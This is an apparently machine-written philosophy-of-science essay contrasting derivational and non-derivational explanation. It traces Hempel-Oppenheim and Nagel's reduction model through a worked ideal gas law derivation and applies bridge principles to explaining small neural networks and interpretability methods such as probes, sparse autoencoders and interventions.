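# Derivational and non-derivational explanation, and explaining neural networks from their weights

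## What is to be explained, and what counts as a derivation

In the philosophy of science, an explanation is an answer to a "why" question, and philosophers have long disagreed about what such an answer must contain. A derivational explanation deduces or calculates the thing explained from stated premises. A non-derivational explanation identifies the factors, causes or mechanisms behind it without deducing it. Philosophers developed both ideas using examples from physics and biology, mostly in debates about reduction, such as whether the facts of heredity follow from facts about molecules. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, provide a new case. A network's weights are a list of numbers that determine its output for each input, so it is natural to ask whether they also explain what the network does.

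A network small enough to work through by hand shows the difference. It has two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and it outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Two units, A and B, sit between the inputs and the output. Unit A adds the inputs together. Unit B adds them, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. The output is A minus twice B.

We can explain why the network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on by calculating the output. The inputs add up to 1, so A is 1 and B is 0, and the output is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. We can also explain it by intervening on the network. Forcing A to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, while forcing B to 0 leaves it at 1, so A matters here and B doesn't. Both explanations are correct, but only the calculation derives the output of 1. An experimenter observes that output, and could reach the second explanation without seeing any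 weights.

### Explanation as deduction from laws

The classic account of explanation by deduction is the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law). The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, illustrate it with a mercury thermometer. When the thermometer is plunged into hot water, the column drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does. Some of the premises are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Others state the conditions of the case, namely that a glass tube partly full of mercury has just gone into hot water. Together they entail that the column will fall and then rise. Hempel and Oppenheim call the premises the explanans and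 the sentence they entail the explanandum.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, and the explanans must contain general laws that the deduction needs, be testable, and be true. They add that the same argument, given beforehand, would have been a prediction, and that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as one. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at speed" doesn't meet this standard, since many tyres blow out without the car overturning. Hempel and Oppenheim treat such explanations as incomplete because at best they indicate a correlation and a direction for further work. They would presumably say the same of the report that A matters and B doesn't.

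The calculation from the weights does better, though it has difficulty meeting the requirement for laws. According to Salmon's *The First Decade (1948-57)*, a lawlike statement on this model is universal in form and unlimited in scope, mentions no particular object, and uses only purely qualitative terms. Galileo's law of falling bodies mentions the earth, so it qualifies only as a law derived from more fundamental ones. Salmon's example of a generalisation that explains nothing is that all the apples in his refrigerator are yellow. Putting a red apple there wouldn't turn it yellow.

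A weight is a fact about one particular network, so it belongs with the conditions rather than the laws. The only other premises are arithmetic and the rule for computing each unit, and neither is a law of nature. One could add the physics of the chip that does the sums, but nobody does this when explaining a network's output. Strictly, the calculation is therefore probably not a deductive-nomological explanation. It is still a derivational one, because a derivational explanation must be deduced from stated premises, but those premises need not include laws. Dropping the requirement for laws is more defensible than it may seem, because critics later found deductions that satisfy all four deductive-nomological requirements and still explain nothing.

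### Reducing a theory and explaining a whole

Much of the debate about derivation was framed as a debate about reduction, which means explaining a theory, law or fact about one level in terms of another, usually a whole in terms of its parts. In 1992 the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar sorted the existing accounts of reduction into three kinds. Theory reduction means deducing a higher-level theory from a lower-level one. Explanatory reduction means explaining features of a whole by features of its parts, even without a theory of either. Constitutive reduction concerns what things consist of, which is hardly in dispute for a neural network.

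Ernest Nagel's 1961 book *The Structure of Science* dominated the study of theory reduction for decades. As Hüttemann and Love point out in *Reduction*, Nagel took reduction to be a special case of deductive-nomological explanation, in which the laws of one science follow logically from the theoretical assumptions of another, given extra statements that link the two vocabularies where they differ.

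William Wimsatt's account of reduction is a form of explanatory reduction. Wimsatt (1976), in *Reductive Explanation*, asked whether reduction is a relation between theories at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology*, which adopts Sarkar's division, Wimsatt instead took a reduction to be a causal explanation of an individual event that redescribes a higher-level state of affairs in terms of its components. Wimsatt built this on Wesley Salmon's account of statistical explanation, in which a factor is relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome, but replaced statistical relevance with causal relevance. Typical examples in *Reductionism and its heuristics* (Wimsatt 2006) are the explanation of a gas's behaviour by colliding molecules, and of the illusory bands people see at the edges of shaded areas by nerve cells that inhibit their neighbours.

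Experiments that remove a part fit Wimsatt's account better than Nagel's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if biologists disable a gene and the animal develops abnormally, they have found a cause of normal development, even if they know nothing about the other genes involved. To deduce normal development from molecular premises, they would need to list every factor that influences it, inside and outside the organism, and nobody has such a list. Defenders of theory reduction have therefore fallen back on saying that the deduction is possible in principle. Wimsatt is rightly suspicious of such claims, because in an empirical subject they reliably indicate that nobody has yet done what is said to be possible.

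For a network, unlike an organism, we have all the premises needed to derive an output, since the weights, the input and the rules for combining the numbers are enough to calculate it. So the objection that the premises are unavailable, which badly damaged Nagel's account in biology, doesn't apply to a single output of a network. If derivations from weights fail to explain, they must fail for some other reason.

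A calculation from weights also doesn't fit neatly on either side of Sarkar's distinction. It is a deduction, as Nagel required, but it uses facts about one system's parts to deduce that system's output, which is not a theory. Biology has mixed cases too. The philosopher Marcel Weber, for example, keeps physical and chemical laws among the premises but uses them to explain a mechanism, such as the one by which nerve cells fire, whereas Nagel would have required the thing explained to be a law or a whole theory.

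### What a neural network is

The two-unit network already contains most of what a large one does. Each unit, or neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. The function in this case is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With x₁ and x₂ for the inputs and y for the output, the whole network is

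A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = A − 2B

The weights here are the 1s that multiply the inputs, the 1 and −2 that multiply A and B, and (in a common loose usage) the constant −1. They are the same for every input. The values of A and B are activations, which depend on the input. The architecture is which units feed into which, and through what function.

This network could not produce the right outputs without ReLU. Without it, the output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The constant would have to be 0 to output 0 with both inputs off, and both weights would have to be 1 to output 1 for either input alone. The output with both inputs on would then be 2, but it should be 0. Adding more layers wouldn't help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

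Larger networks stack units in layers, each of which takes its input from the layer below. AlexNet, an example given in a Nautilus article, has more than 60 million weights and sorts photographs into categories as fine as Shih Tzu and Pomeranian. The networks behind today's chatbots, which process text as a series of words or word fragments, also use attention. At each position in the text, an attention unit uses the activations to compute how much to draw on each earlier position, then adds in information from those positions in those proportions.

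Training sets the weights of such a network. It starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions the network performs well, but its makers did not choose the weights by hand and mostly can't interpret them.

### What interpretability researchers want to know

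Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, describes the usual procedure as reverse engineering, which means breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. Individual neurons are often the wrong parts to use, because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or task that the activations represent, and for circuits, which are sets of parts and connections that carry out one behaviour.

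The field mostly describes its own explanations in terms closer to Wimsatt's than to Nagel's. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) classes them as causal and mechanistic. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends that AI researchers borrow discovery strategies from the life sciences, arguing that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole. But in defining success, Sharkey and colleagues count a network's decision-making as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. The predictive part of this standard is very nearly what Hempel and Oppenheim asked for in 1948. A list of the units that matter meets it only if the list also includes enough about what those units compute.

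### Choosing the explanandum

Removing unit B doesn't change the output when only one input is on, but changes it from 0 to 2 when both are on. So B is irrelevant to why the network outputs 1 when one input is on, but indispensable to why it outputs 1 *only* then. We therefore need to specify exactly what is to be explained before arguing about whether an explanation works.

Hempel and Oppenheim said that the explanandum is the sentence describing a phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. Hempel later let the word cover both, in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962). In a derivation, the explanandum has to be the sentence, because only a sentence can follow from premises. Someone has to notice a behaviour before describing it, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that studying a model from the outside is a good way to find new things to explain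 and to catalogue what about them needs explaining.

"Why does the network do that?" can mean at least four things. The easiest to answer is why the network gives a particular output on a particular input. The output follows from the weights, the architecture and the input, and this derivation is available for a network of any size, because a computer carries it out every time it runs the network. But the derivation can involve billions of multiplications, and it may not help anyone understand the output.

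Deriving accuracy over all inputs also requires specifying which inputs are possible, how often each occurs and which output counts as correct, none of which is in the weights. The small network has only four possible inputs, so four short calculations are enough. A network with thirty on-off input units has more than a billion possible inputs, and each extra unit doubles the number. At that scale a useful derivation has to cover many inputs with one argument, much as physicists derive Galileo's law from Newton's laws once, rather than again for every falling stone.

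Asking which algorithm the network uses is different again, because accuracy doesn't reveal it. Here is another network for the same task:

C = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

D = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = C + D

This network gives the right output on all four inputs, as the original does. But the original counts how many inputs are on and corrects for a count above one, while this one measures how far apart the inputs are. When both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. To derive a conclusion about the algorithm, one needs both the weights and a statement of what it takes for a set of weights to "count" or "compare". The algorithm can be surprising. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer (a network built around attention) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might do such sums by simple carrying, but the network used a method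 based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

The explanandum may also be a single network or a whole class, and it is easy to prove something about one network and then claim it for the whole class. In a well-known case from biology, Kenneth Schaffner, who revised Nagel's model for use in genetics, offered a molecular account of dominance, in which one version of a gene masks another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the account shows how one particular version dominates another, whereas dominance in general can arise from many molecular arrangements. Similarly, deriving how the counting network detects a single input doesn't explain how networks in general do it, since the comparing network does it differently.

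Finally, one can ask why training produced these weights and not others. Here the weights are the conclusion, so they can't also be premises. The premises have to be the starting weights, the training examples and their order, and the rule for adjusting the weights, and someone who has only the finished network has none of these. The examples alone would not be enough. Both small networks get all four possible inputs right, so if training produced the counting network rather than the comparing one, the reason must lie partly in the starting weights or in how the rule changed them.

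## Setting out a derivation with Nagel's model

In the calculation from the weights of the two-unit network, the premises and conclusion share a vocabulary because both describe numbers inside the network. Philosophers have mostly argued about harder cases, where the vocabularies differ, such as when the premises are about molecules and the conclusion is about temperature. Ernest Nagel's model of reduction is still the usual starting point for setting out such a derivation.

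In *The Structure of Science*, Nagel calls the explaining theory the primary science and the explained theory the secondary science. His procedure is to state both theories, connect the terms of the secondary science to terms of the primary one, and deduce the laws of the secondary science. The next step is to check that the deduction achieves something, because anyone can deduce a law from premises chosen for the purpose.

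### Stating two theories and connecting them

Nagel wants every premise stated explicitly, in terms with fixed meanings, though he admits that hardly any active science comes close to this. He also wants the most general postulates kept apart from special assumptions about one type of system. In explaining gases, the general postulates are Newton's laws of motion, and one special assumption is that gas molecules are tiny and perfectly elastic. We can change the special assumptions, keep Newton's laws, and still say that mechanics explains the result. The deduction can also omit laws that are used only to test the theory. Astronomers who test Newton's theory of gravitation with a camera on a telescope rely on the laws of optics and chemistry, but nobody expects the theory of gravitation to explain those laws.

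In a homogeneous reduction, the secondary science has no terms of its own. Galileo's law of falling bodies is about distances, times and accelerations, which are also terms in Newton's mechanics, so the only obstacle to deducing the law is mathematical. In an inhomogeneous reduction (Nagel's word is "heterogeneous"), the secondary science has at least one term that the primary science lacks. For example, thermodynamics has the term "temperature", which doesn't occur in the postulates of mechanics.

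The missing term is a problem because we can't deduce a law about temperature from premises that never mention it. We can deduce some statements that mention temperature, but they don't restrict what the temperature is. For example, "the molecules are moving" implies that either the molecules are moving or the gas is at 300 kelvin, but it also implies that either they are moving or the gas is not at 300 kelvin. Nagel therefore requires an extra assumption that relates temperature to something the primary science describes. He calls this requirement connectability, and later writers call the assumption a bridge principle or bridge law. His other formal requirement, derivability, is that the laws of the secondary science follow logically from those of the primary science together with the bridge principles.

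Nagel argues that knowing the position and momentum of every particle, and all the forces between them, is not enough to predict a single temperature by logic alone. The prediction also requires a bridge principle, even for the intelligence Laplace imagined, which he thought could use that knowledge to predict the future in every detail.

### Deriving the gas law

Nagel's main example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and which he calls the Boyle-Charles law. The derivation below closely follows the one in Tešić's *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*.

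Put N molecules, each of mass m, in a cube with sides of length L. Suppose that they are so small that we can ignore their size, that they exert no forces on each other at a distance, and that they lose no energy when they bounce. A molecule travelling towards the right-hand wall at velocity vₓ bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ. It crosses the cube, bounces off the opposite wall and returns after a time of 2L/vₓ. The average force that it exerts on the right-hand wall is the momentum it delivers divided by the time between hits, which comes to mvₓ²/L. Adding up all the molecules gives a force of Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/L, where the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules. Pressure is force divided by area. The wall has area L² and the cube has volume V = L³, so

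(1) PV = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩

A molecule's squared speed, v², is the sum of its squared velocities in the three directions. If the molecules move equally in all directions, each direction contributes a third of the average, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ = ⟨v²⟩/3. Write E for a molecule's kinetic energy, ½mv². Then

(2) PV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩

We now have a law about pressure and volume, but temperature hasn't appeared. To bring it in we add the bridge principle, in which T is the temperature in kelvin and k is a fixed number called Boltzmann's constant:

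(3) ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT

Substituting (3) into (2) gives the ideal gas law:

(4) PV = NkT

For example, one mole of helium (6.02 × 10²³ atoms) might be held at 300 kelvin (27 °C) in 0.0249 cubic metres, a cube about 29 centimetres across. By the bridge principle, the average kinetic energy of an atom is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or 6.21 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Putting this into (2) gives a pressure of about 100,000 pascals, roughly atmospheric pressure. If we were instead told how fast the atoms were moving, typically about 1,370 metres per second, we could get the same pressure from (2) without knowing the temperature, so we need the bridge principle only when the conclusion is about temperature.

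The premises come from several places:

| What the derivation uses | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A bounce changes momentum by 2mvₓ, and force is momentum delivered per second | Newton's mechanics |
| Pressure is average force per unit area | A definition within mechanics |
| Molecules are tiny, elastic and exert no forces at a distance | A special assumption about gases |
| Average motion is the same in every direction | A statistical assumption |
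| ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT | The bridge principle |

Less than half of the table is mechanics, though people often describe this derivation as reducing the gas law to mechanics. The statistical assumption doesn't follow from Newton's laws. If every molecule moved left and right along parallel lines, the gas would obey those laws but press on only two walls of the cube. Nagel's own version of the assumption is stronger. He divides the container into small cells and the possible velocities into small intervals, and supposes that a molecule is equally likely to occupy any combination of the two, subject to limits such as the total energy. Deriving the gas law requires only the averages, not the distribution of energy among the molecules or the assumption about collisions that Boltzmann made to explain why gases settle into equilibrium.

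Nagel distinguishes connectability from derivability because a bridge principle doesn't guarantee a deduction. Equation (3) lets us replace T with an expression about molecules, which turns the gas law into equation (2). We still have to derive (2) from mechanics and the assumptions about gases. If we couldn't, we might add (2) to the kinetic theory as a new postulate and deduce the gas law from that, but the postulate might add very little to what the theory explains.

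### Meaning, convention or fact

Nagel sees three ways to read a bridge principle. The first is to read it as true by meaning, like "a bachelor is unmarried". He rules this out for temperature, because people who say that the milk is at 10 °C know what they mean, and few of them mean anything about molecules.

Nagel thinks the bridge principle can be a factual hypothesis as well as a convention. His reason is that kinetic theory connects the average energy of molecules to other things we can measure, such as a gas's viscosity and how well it conducts heat. We can calculate the energy from those and see whether it is proportional to the temperature. The argument that the principle is a convention assumes that nobody can measure the energy directly, so physicists have to stipulate that temperature measures it, and no experiment could prove a stipulation wrong. The assumption about measurement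 is open to doubt, since Otto Stern had timed atoms in a beam by 1920.

He concludes that the same equation can be a convention in one presentation of the theory and a hypothesis in another, depending on which links between theory and experiment the presentation lays down first. For example, a gas thermometer uses the pressure and volume of a thin gas to measure temperature. If we define temperature as what it measures, the gas law is close to true by definition, and (2) and (4) together give the bridge principle. If we define temperature another way, both the gas law and the bridge principle could turn out to be false.

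Nagel argues that redefining "temperature" as average molecular energy doesn't remove the need for a bridge principle, because the law we set out to explain used the word in its old sense. After the redefinition, we can deduce a sentence with the same words as the gas law but a different meaning. To get back to the original law, we have to assume that bodies with a certain temperature in the old sense also have it in the new sense, which is the bridge principle again. This seems right, since changing a word's definition can't produce information about what thermometers do.

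Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, reports the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's objection that Nagel's bridge laws are brute and unexplained, which Kim thinks leaves the reduction philosophically empty. For temperature, at least, we can partly explain the link to average kinetic energy. Tešić describes two gases separated by a movable, frictionless piston. The piston shifts until the pressures balance, but it keeps jiggling because molecules strike it unevenly. The jiggling passes energy from one gas to the other until their average kinetic energies are equal. Two bodies that interact for long enough also reach the same temperature. This gives us good reason to treat temperature as a function of average kinetic energy, and the simple proportionality in (3) comes from our choice of temperature scale.

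According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, "New Wave" reductionists such as Paul Churchland and John Bickle also object that scientists don't use bridge principles to discover reductions, but infer the principles after noticing that two theories match. This fits the gas law, where comparing (2) with (4) makes the link almost obvious. But how people find a bridge principle doesn't settle whether the deduction needs it.

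### Conditions that logic can't supply

If the gas law were the only law we could deduce from the kinetic theory, the only evidence for the bridge principle would be the gas law itself, and we would have assumed roughly what we wanted to prove. Nagel says the theory would be "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered". His non-formal conditions are meant to exclude cases like this.

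The premises must have evidence of their own. Requiring them to be known to be true would be too strict, but they can't be assumed just to make the deduction work. Chemists already had reasons to believe in molecules, from the quantities in which substances react, and mechanics had succeeded in many fields unrelated to gases.

A good reduction also unifies different laws. The constant in the gas law depends on the number of molecules in a given amount of gas, as do constants in other laws. Physicists can estimate that number from thermal measurements, the jiggling of small particles in a liquid, or the structure of crystals, and the estimates agree, so evidence for one law is indirect evidence for the others. This unification is much more impressive than the half-page deduction and is the best reason to take the deduction seriously.

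Finally, the primary science should add to the laws of the secondary science or correct them. The kinetic theory does this when we drop the assumption that molecules have no size and don't attract each other.

Under these conditions, whether one theory reduces to another depends on when they are compared. Thermodynamics reduces to the statistical mechanics of the late nineteenth century but not to the mechanics of 1700, which had no suitable assumptions about molecules. Nagel adds that a successful reduction may still not be very useful. When botanists most needed a classification of plants, a physical and chemical theory of living things might only have distracted them.

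### Deducing a law that is slightly false

A valid deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. So if an old law is slightly wrong, no true theory entails it. Feyerabend (1962), in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, used this against one of Nagel's favourite examples. According to Galileo's law, a body falling near the ground accelerates at a constant rate. According to Newton's theory, gravity gets stronger as the body nears the earth, so its acceleration increases. Over a fall of 100 metres the increase is only about 0.003 per cent, far too little for Galileo to have noticed, but the two theories still contradict each other. To deduce Galileo's law exactly, we would have to add the false premise that gravity is equally strong throughout the fall.

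The gas law has the same problem. The deduction of (4) is valid, but real molecules take up space and attract one another, so at least one of its premises is false of every real gas.

Kenneth Schaffner answered in 1967 by proposing to deduce a corrected version of the old law instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* lists his conditions. The corrected law must follow from the primary theory, with bridge principles where necessary. It must predict more accurately than the old law in almost all cases, and explain why the old law was wrong yet worked as well as it did. The two laws must also be strongly analogous, for instance by giving very similar numbers.

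Van der Waals's equation for gases fits this description well:

(P + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT

The number b corrects for the space that each molecule takes up, which leaves less room for the others to move in. The number a corrects for the attraction between molecules, which lowers the pressure on the walls. Both numbers vary from gas to gas. When V is large, both corrections are negligible and we are left with the ideal gas law. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 0.0249 cubic metres, the two equations differ by less than half a per cent. If we squeeze the same gas into one litre, the ideal gas law gives about 2.5 million pascals and van der Waals's equation about 2.2 million, which is much closer to the actual pressure. This is why the ideal gas law works for thin gases but not for dense ones.

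Nagel had already used this example in 1961 to show how a reduction can improve on the laws it explains. He kept Newton's laws and changed only the special assumptions about molecules. Schaffner built the correction into the definition of reduction. His main example was the reduction of optics to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, in which the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld obtained modified versions of Fresnel's laws for how much polarised light a surface reflects.

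This doesn't fully answer Feyerabend, because van der Waals's equation isn't exactly true either. A defender of Nagel eventually has to accept that approximation is good enough. Feyerabend had already argued that deducibility was the core of the orthodox account, so anyone who settles for approximation has abandoned the account, and that approximation has an "essentially subjective" element.

Nagel accepted approximation in 1970. Butterfield defends him by arguing that we neither have nor need a general rule for how close is close enough. We only need to be able to deduce, in a given case, that the old law is approximately true, and to work out how good the approximation is. I don't think the figure of 0.003 per cent is subjective, and we calculate it from the same theory that contradicts Galileo's law. Whether an error of that size matters depends on what we want the law for. But Feyerabend's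 logical point still holds, and Sahotra Sarkar's *Nagel on reduction* concedes it more fully than Nagel did, by replacing strict deduction with a broader class of inferences that includes approximations.

*Babies, Bathwater and Derivational Reduction* (1978) argues that philosophers who invent corrected theories turn reduction into an armchair exercise of little interest to working scientists. This objection is strong when a philosopher invents the correction to save a deduction, but much weaker against van der Waals's equation, which physicists wanted anyway.

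### Reductions that come too easily

The formal conditions also count too many cases as reductions, and *Scientific Reduction* gives three examples. Every theory entails itself, so every theory would reduce to itself. An inconsistent theory entails everything, so every theory would reduce to any inconsistent one. Finally, reduction is supposed to run in one direction, from the less basic theory to the more basic, but two theories can entail each other, so each would reduce to the other.

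The gas law is close to an example of the last problem. We can deduce PV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩ from PV = NkT and the bridge principle. So we can derive a law about molecules from a law of thermodynamics as easily as the reverse.

Nagel's non-formal conditions answer most of these objections. No inconsistent theory is well supported by evidence, and deducing a theory from itself neither unifies nor corrects anything. The kinetic theory yields many laws besides the gas law, including better ones, whereas the gas law plus the bridge principle will never yield Newton's laws of motion. The objections therefore succeed only against the two formal conditions alone, which Nagel said were not enough. Because the non-formal conditions also matter, we can't tell whether a reduction is good just by checking the proof.

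### Reduction without theories

Other philosophers, including David Hull, shared Wimsatt's objection that Nagel's model covers only relations between theories.

One reply is to define "theory" broadly. Butterfield treats a theory as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them, and doesn't require a formal language. On that definition, a detailed description of a single system is a theory. The formal part of Nagel's model then still applies, but little of the non-formal part does, because a description of one system doesn't unify a range of laws and there may be no older theory for it to correct.

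Nagel's remarks are sometimes less restrictive than his model. He wrote that if scientists found the detailed physical, chemical and physiological conditions under which headaches occur, they would have explained headaches, and the headaches would be no less real. That sounds more like finding a mechanism than deducing one theory from another. Schaffner later made room for partial reductions, which explain some cases of a phenomenon by its parts and may fall short of a straightforward derivation. But accepting partial reductions concedes most of what Wimsatt wanted.

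### Two later defences

By the 2000s many philosophers regarded Nagel's model as obsolete. In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) argue that it is the right analysis of relations between theories. They hold that the supposed difficulties with the model either disappear on closer inspection or are substantive philosophical questions rather than decisive arguments against it.

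Their version, which Tešić sets out in detail, combines Nagel's model with Schaffner's. We first add assumptions about the particular case to the primary theory and deduce a special version of it, which for the gas law is equation (2). We then use bridge principles to translate this result into the secondary theory's terms, giving equation (4). Finally, we show that the translated result is strongly analogous to the law we wanted to explain. Here the two are identical, so this last step needs no further argument.

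They also add restrictions that answer some of the earlier objections. The old law must not follow from the added assumptions alone, and those assumptions must use concepts from the primary theory. The corrected law must share the essential terms of the old one and fit the evidence at least as well. They treat bridge principles as factual claims that scientists put forward, and in which different scientists may have different degrees of confidence. A bridge principle can state a mere correlation, so there is no need to prove that temperature *is* average kinetic energy.

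For Nagel, a reduction was a kind of explanation. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues welcome explanation but think the main aims of reduction are consistency and confirmation. If two theories describe the same things, we want to know that they don't contradict each other, and we expect evidence for one to support the other. Tešić argues that the probabilities Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues used to model this sharing of evidence conflict with their own account of reduction, but that a modest revision fixes the problem. The change of aim matters more, because a deduction could meet all their conditions without explaining anything.

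Butterfield defends an even purer form of the idea, in which one theory is reducible to another if we can add a definition of each of the first theory's terms to the second and then prove all of the first theory's theorems. He thinks that whether to reserve "reduction" for deductions that also explain is largely a question of terminology. He also rejects the popular argument that reduction fails when many different physical arrangements can realise the same property.

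Nagel adds that whether one theory can be deduced from another depends on exactly which theories we mean. A basic version of statistical mechanics for an isolated system follows from the mechanics of its particles, given suitable definitions. Some physicists include a further hypothesis in the theory, that the system eventually comes arbitrarily close to every state with the same energy. That hypothesis does not follow from the general mechanics, so their version of the theory cannot be deduced from it.

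Butterfield also points out that deductions from parts to wholes owe much of their success to luck. As far as we know, no fundamental force appears only when enough particles come together. The philosopher C. D. Broad suggested that chemical compounds might involve such forces, which was a reasonable guess at the time. If he had been right, studying particles in pairs would not have told us how large collections behave.

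Butterfield also puts no limit on how long a definition or proof can be. A theory would still count as reduced if one ran to a million pages, too long for any human to write down.

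## Linking weights to the words of the explanation

The weights of a network are numbers, and calculating with them gives more numbers. The things we want explained are usually in words. Suppose a network sorts messages by topic, and we want to know why it outputs "travel" whenever a message mentions a city. From the weights we might derive that it outputs "travel" whenever a certain sum of activations is large enough, but cities don't come into it. To get to cities we need a bridge principle, such as this one:

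The input mentions a city if and only if the activation's projection on direction d exceeds t.

The activations in one layer form a list of numbers, h, and d is another list of the same length, scaled so that its squares add up to 1. To find the projection, d·h, we multiply the lists together entry by entry and add up the results. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), the projection is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. With t at 1.5, the principle implies that this message mentions a city. The derivation then has two premises:

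(1) If d·h exceeds t, the network outputs "travel". (From the weights of the later layers.)

(2) The input mentions a city if and only if d·h exceeds t. (The bridge principle.)

(3) So if the input mentions a city, the network outputs "travel".

Sometimes we can derive the bridge principle too. In the counting network from the first section, unit A equals the number of inputs that are on. This follows from A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), because we can define that number using x₁ and x₂. Nobody has a definition like that for "mentions a city". A list of city names would wrongly match "a nice bath" and miss "the capital of Peru". We can label a thousand messages by hand and calculate the projection for each, but the principle also covers every other message.

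### What kind of link this is

Nagel thought a bridge principle could be a truth of meaning, a convention or a factual hypothesis. The city principle isn't a truth of meaning, since people talked about cities long before there were activations to measure.

The principle we need is a factual hypothesis, which a message about Paris Hilton could refute. It can look like a convention because researchers often name a direction "the city feature". After that, "the city feature is active" just means that d·h exceeds t, and no experiment could show otherwise. But we learn nothing about messages by naming a direction, just as we learned nothing about thermometers by redefining "temperature".

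The choice of t is partly conventional. If every city message has a projection above 2 and every other message has one below 1, any t between 1 and 2 will work. If the two groups overlap, no t makes the principle exactly true, and the conclusion then has exceptions too. For example, if 97 per cent of city messages exceed t, premise (1) guarantees "travel" for at least those 97 per cent. In a derivation with several such links, the exceptions can add up.

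Researchers often want to make the stronger claim that the direction *represents* cities. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three criteria for representation. The activation has to carry information about cities, the network has to use that information, and the activation has to be capable of misrepresenting. The last criterion is hard to reconcile with the "if and only if" in the bridge principle. When "Paris Hilton" pushes the projection above t, the bridge principle is false, but someone who thinks the direction represents cities can say that the network made a mistake. They then need a reason to call it a mistake. Geiger and colleagues base theirs on the direction's causal role, since the rest of the network uses a high projection as a sign of a city and gives wrong answers when there isn't one.

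### Evidence for a bridge principle

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the activations. Here they would label messages by hand, record h for each, and look for the d and t that best separate city messages from the rest. If the same d and t also work on messages kept out of the training, that is direct evidence for premise (2), but not evidence that the network uses the direction. A complex probe may just memorise the right answers, and researchers have long disputed how complex a probe should be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) say in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this dispute was never settled.

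A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time. In the simplest design, the strength of each direction d is ReLU(d·h − t), which is above zero exactly when the projection exceeds t. Training sets d and t without using the word "city". Researchers choose that word afterwards, by reading the messages that switch the direction on and looking for what they have in common, so the word is only as reliable as the sample of messages they read. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) groups sparse autoencoders with several other methods that get a feature's value by projecting activations onto a line.

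An intervention changes an activation partway through a run to see what happens to the output. In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from a run on another input. For example, we might take the projection from "flights to Lima", insert it while the network processes "flights of stairs", and see whether the output becomes "travel". This mainly tests premise (1), and it can succeed even when the word in the bridge principle is wrong. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked twelve neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the twelve neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values barely changed from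 question to question. The neurons affected the model's preference for the right answer, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital.

### One law, many realisations

Even a well-supported bridge principle applies to only one network. If we train the network again from different starting weights, "mentions a city" will probably correspond to a different direction. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this kind of variety to argue against reduction in general. In one of his examples, economic laws cover all monetary payments, but people have paid with coins, cheques and strings of shells, which have nothing interesting in common physically.

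Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, sets out the structure of the argument. A higher-level law says that whatever has property P also has Q. A thing can have P by having any one of the lower-level properties A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ. Lower-level laws say that whatever has A₁ has B₁, whatever has A₂ has B₂, and so on, and each B is a way of having Q. The bridge principle for P is then "P if and only if A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ", with a similar one for Q. The lower-level counterpart of the original law is

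If A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ, then B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ.

Fodor objects that this isn't a law. He thinks laws relate natural kinds, and "coin or cheque or string of shells" isn't a natural kind in physics. So physics has no law for the economic law to reduce to.

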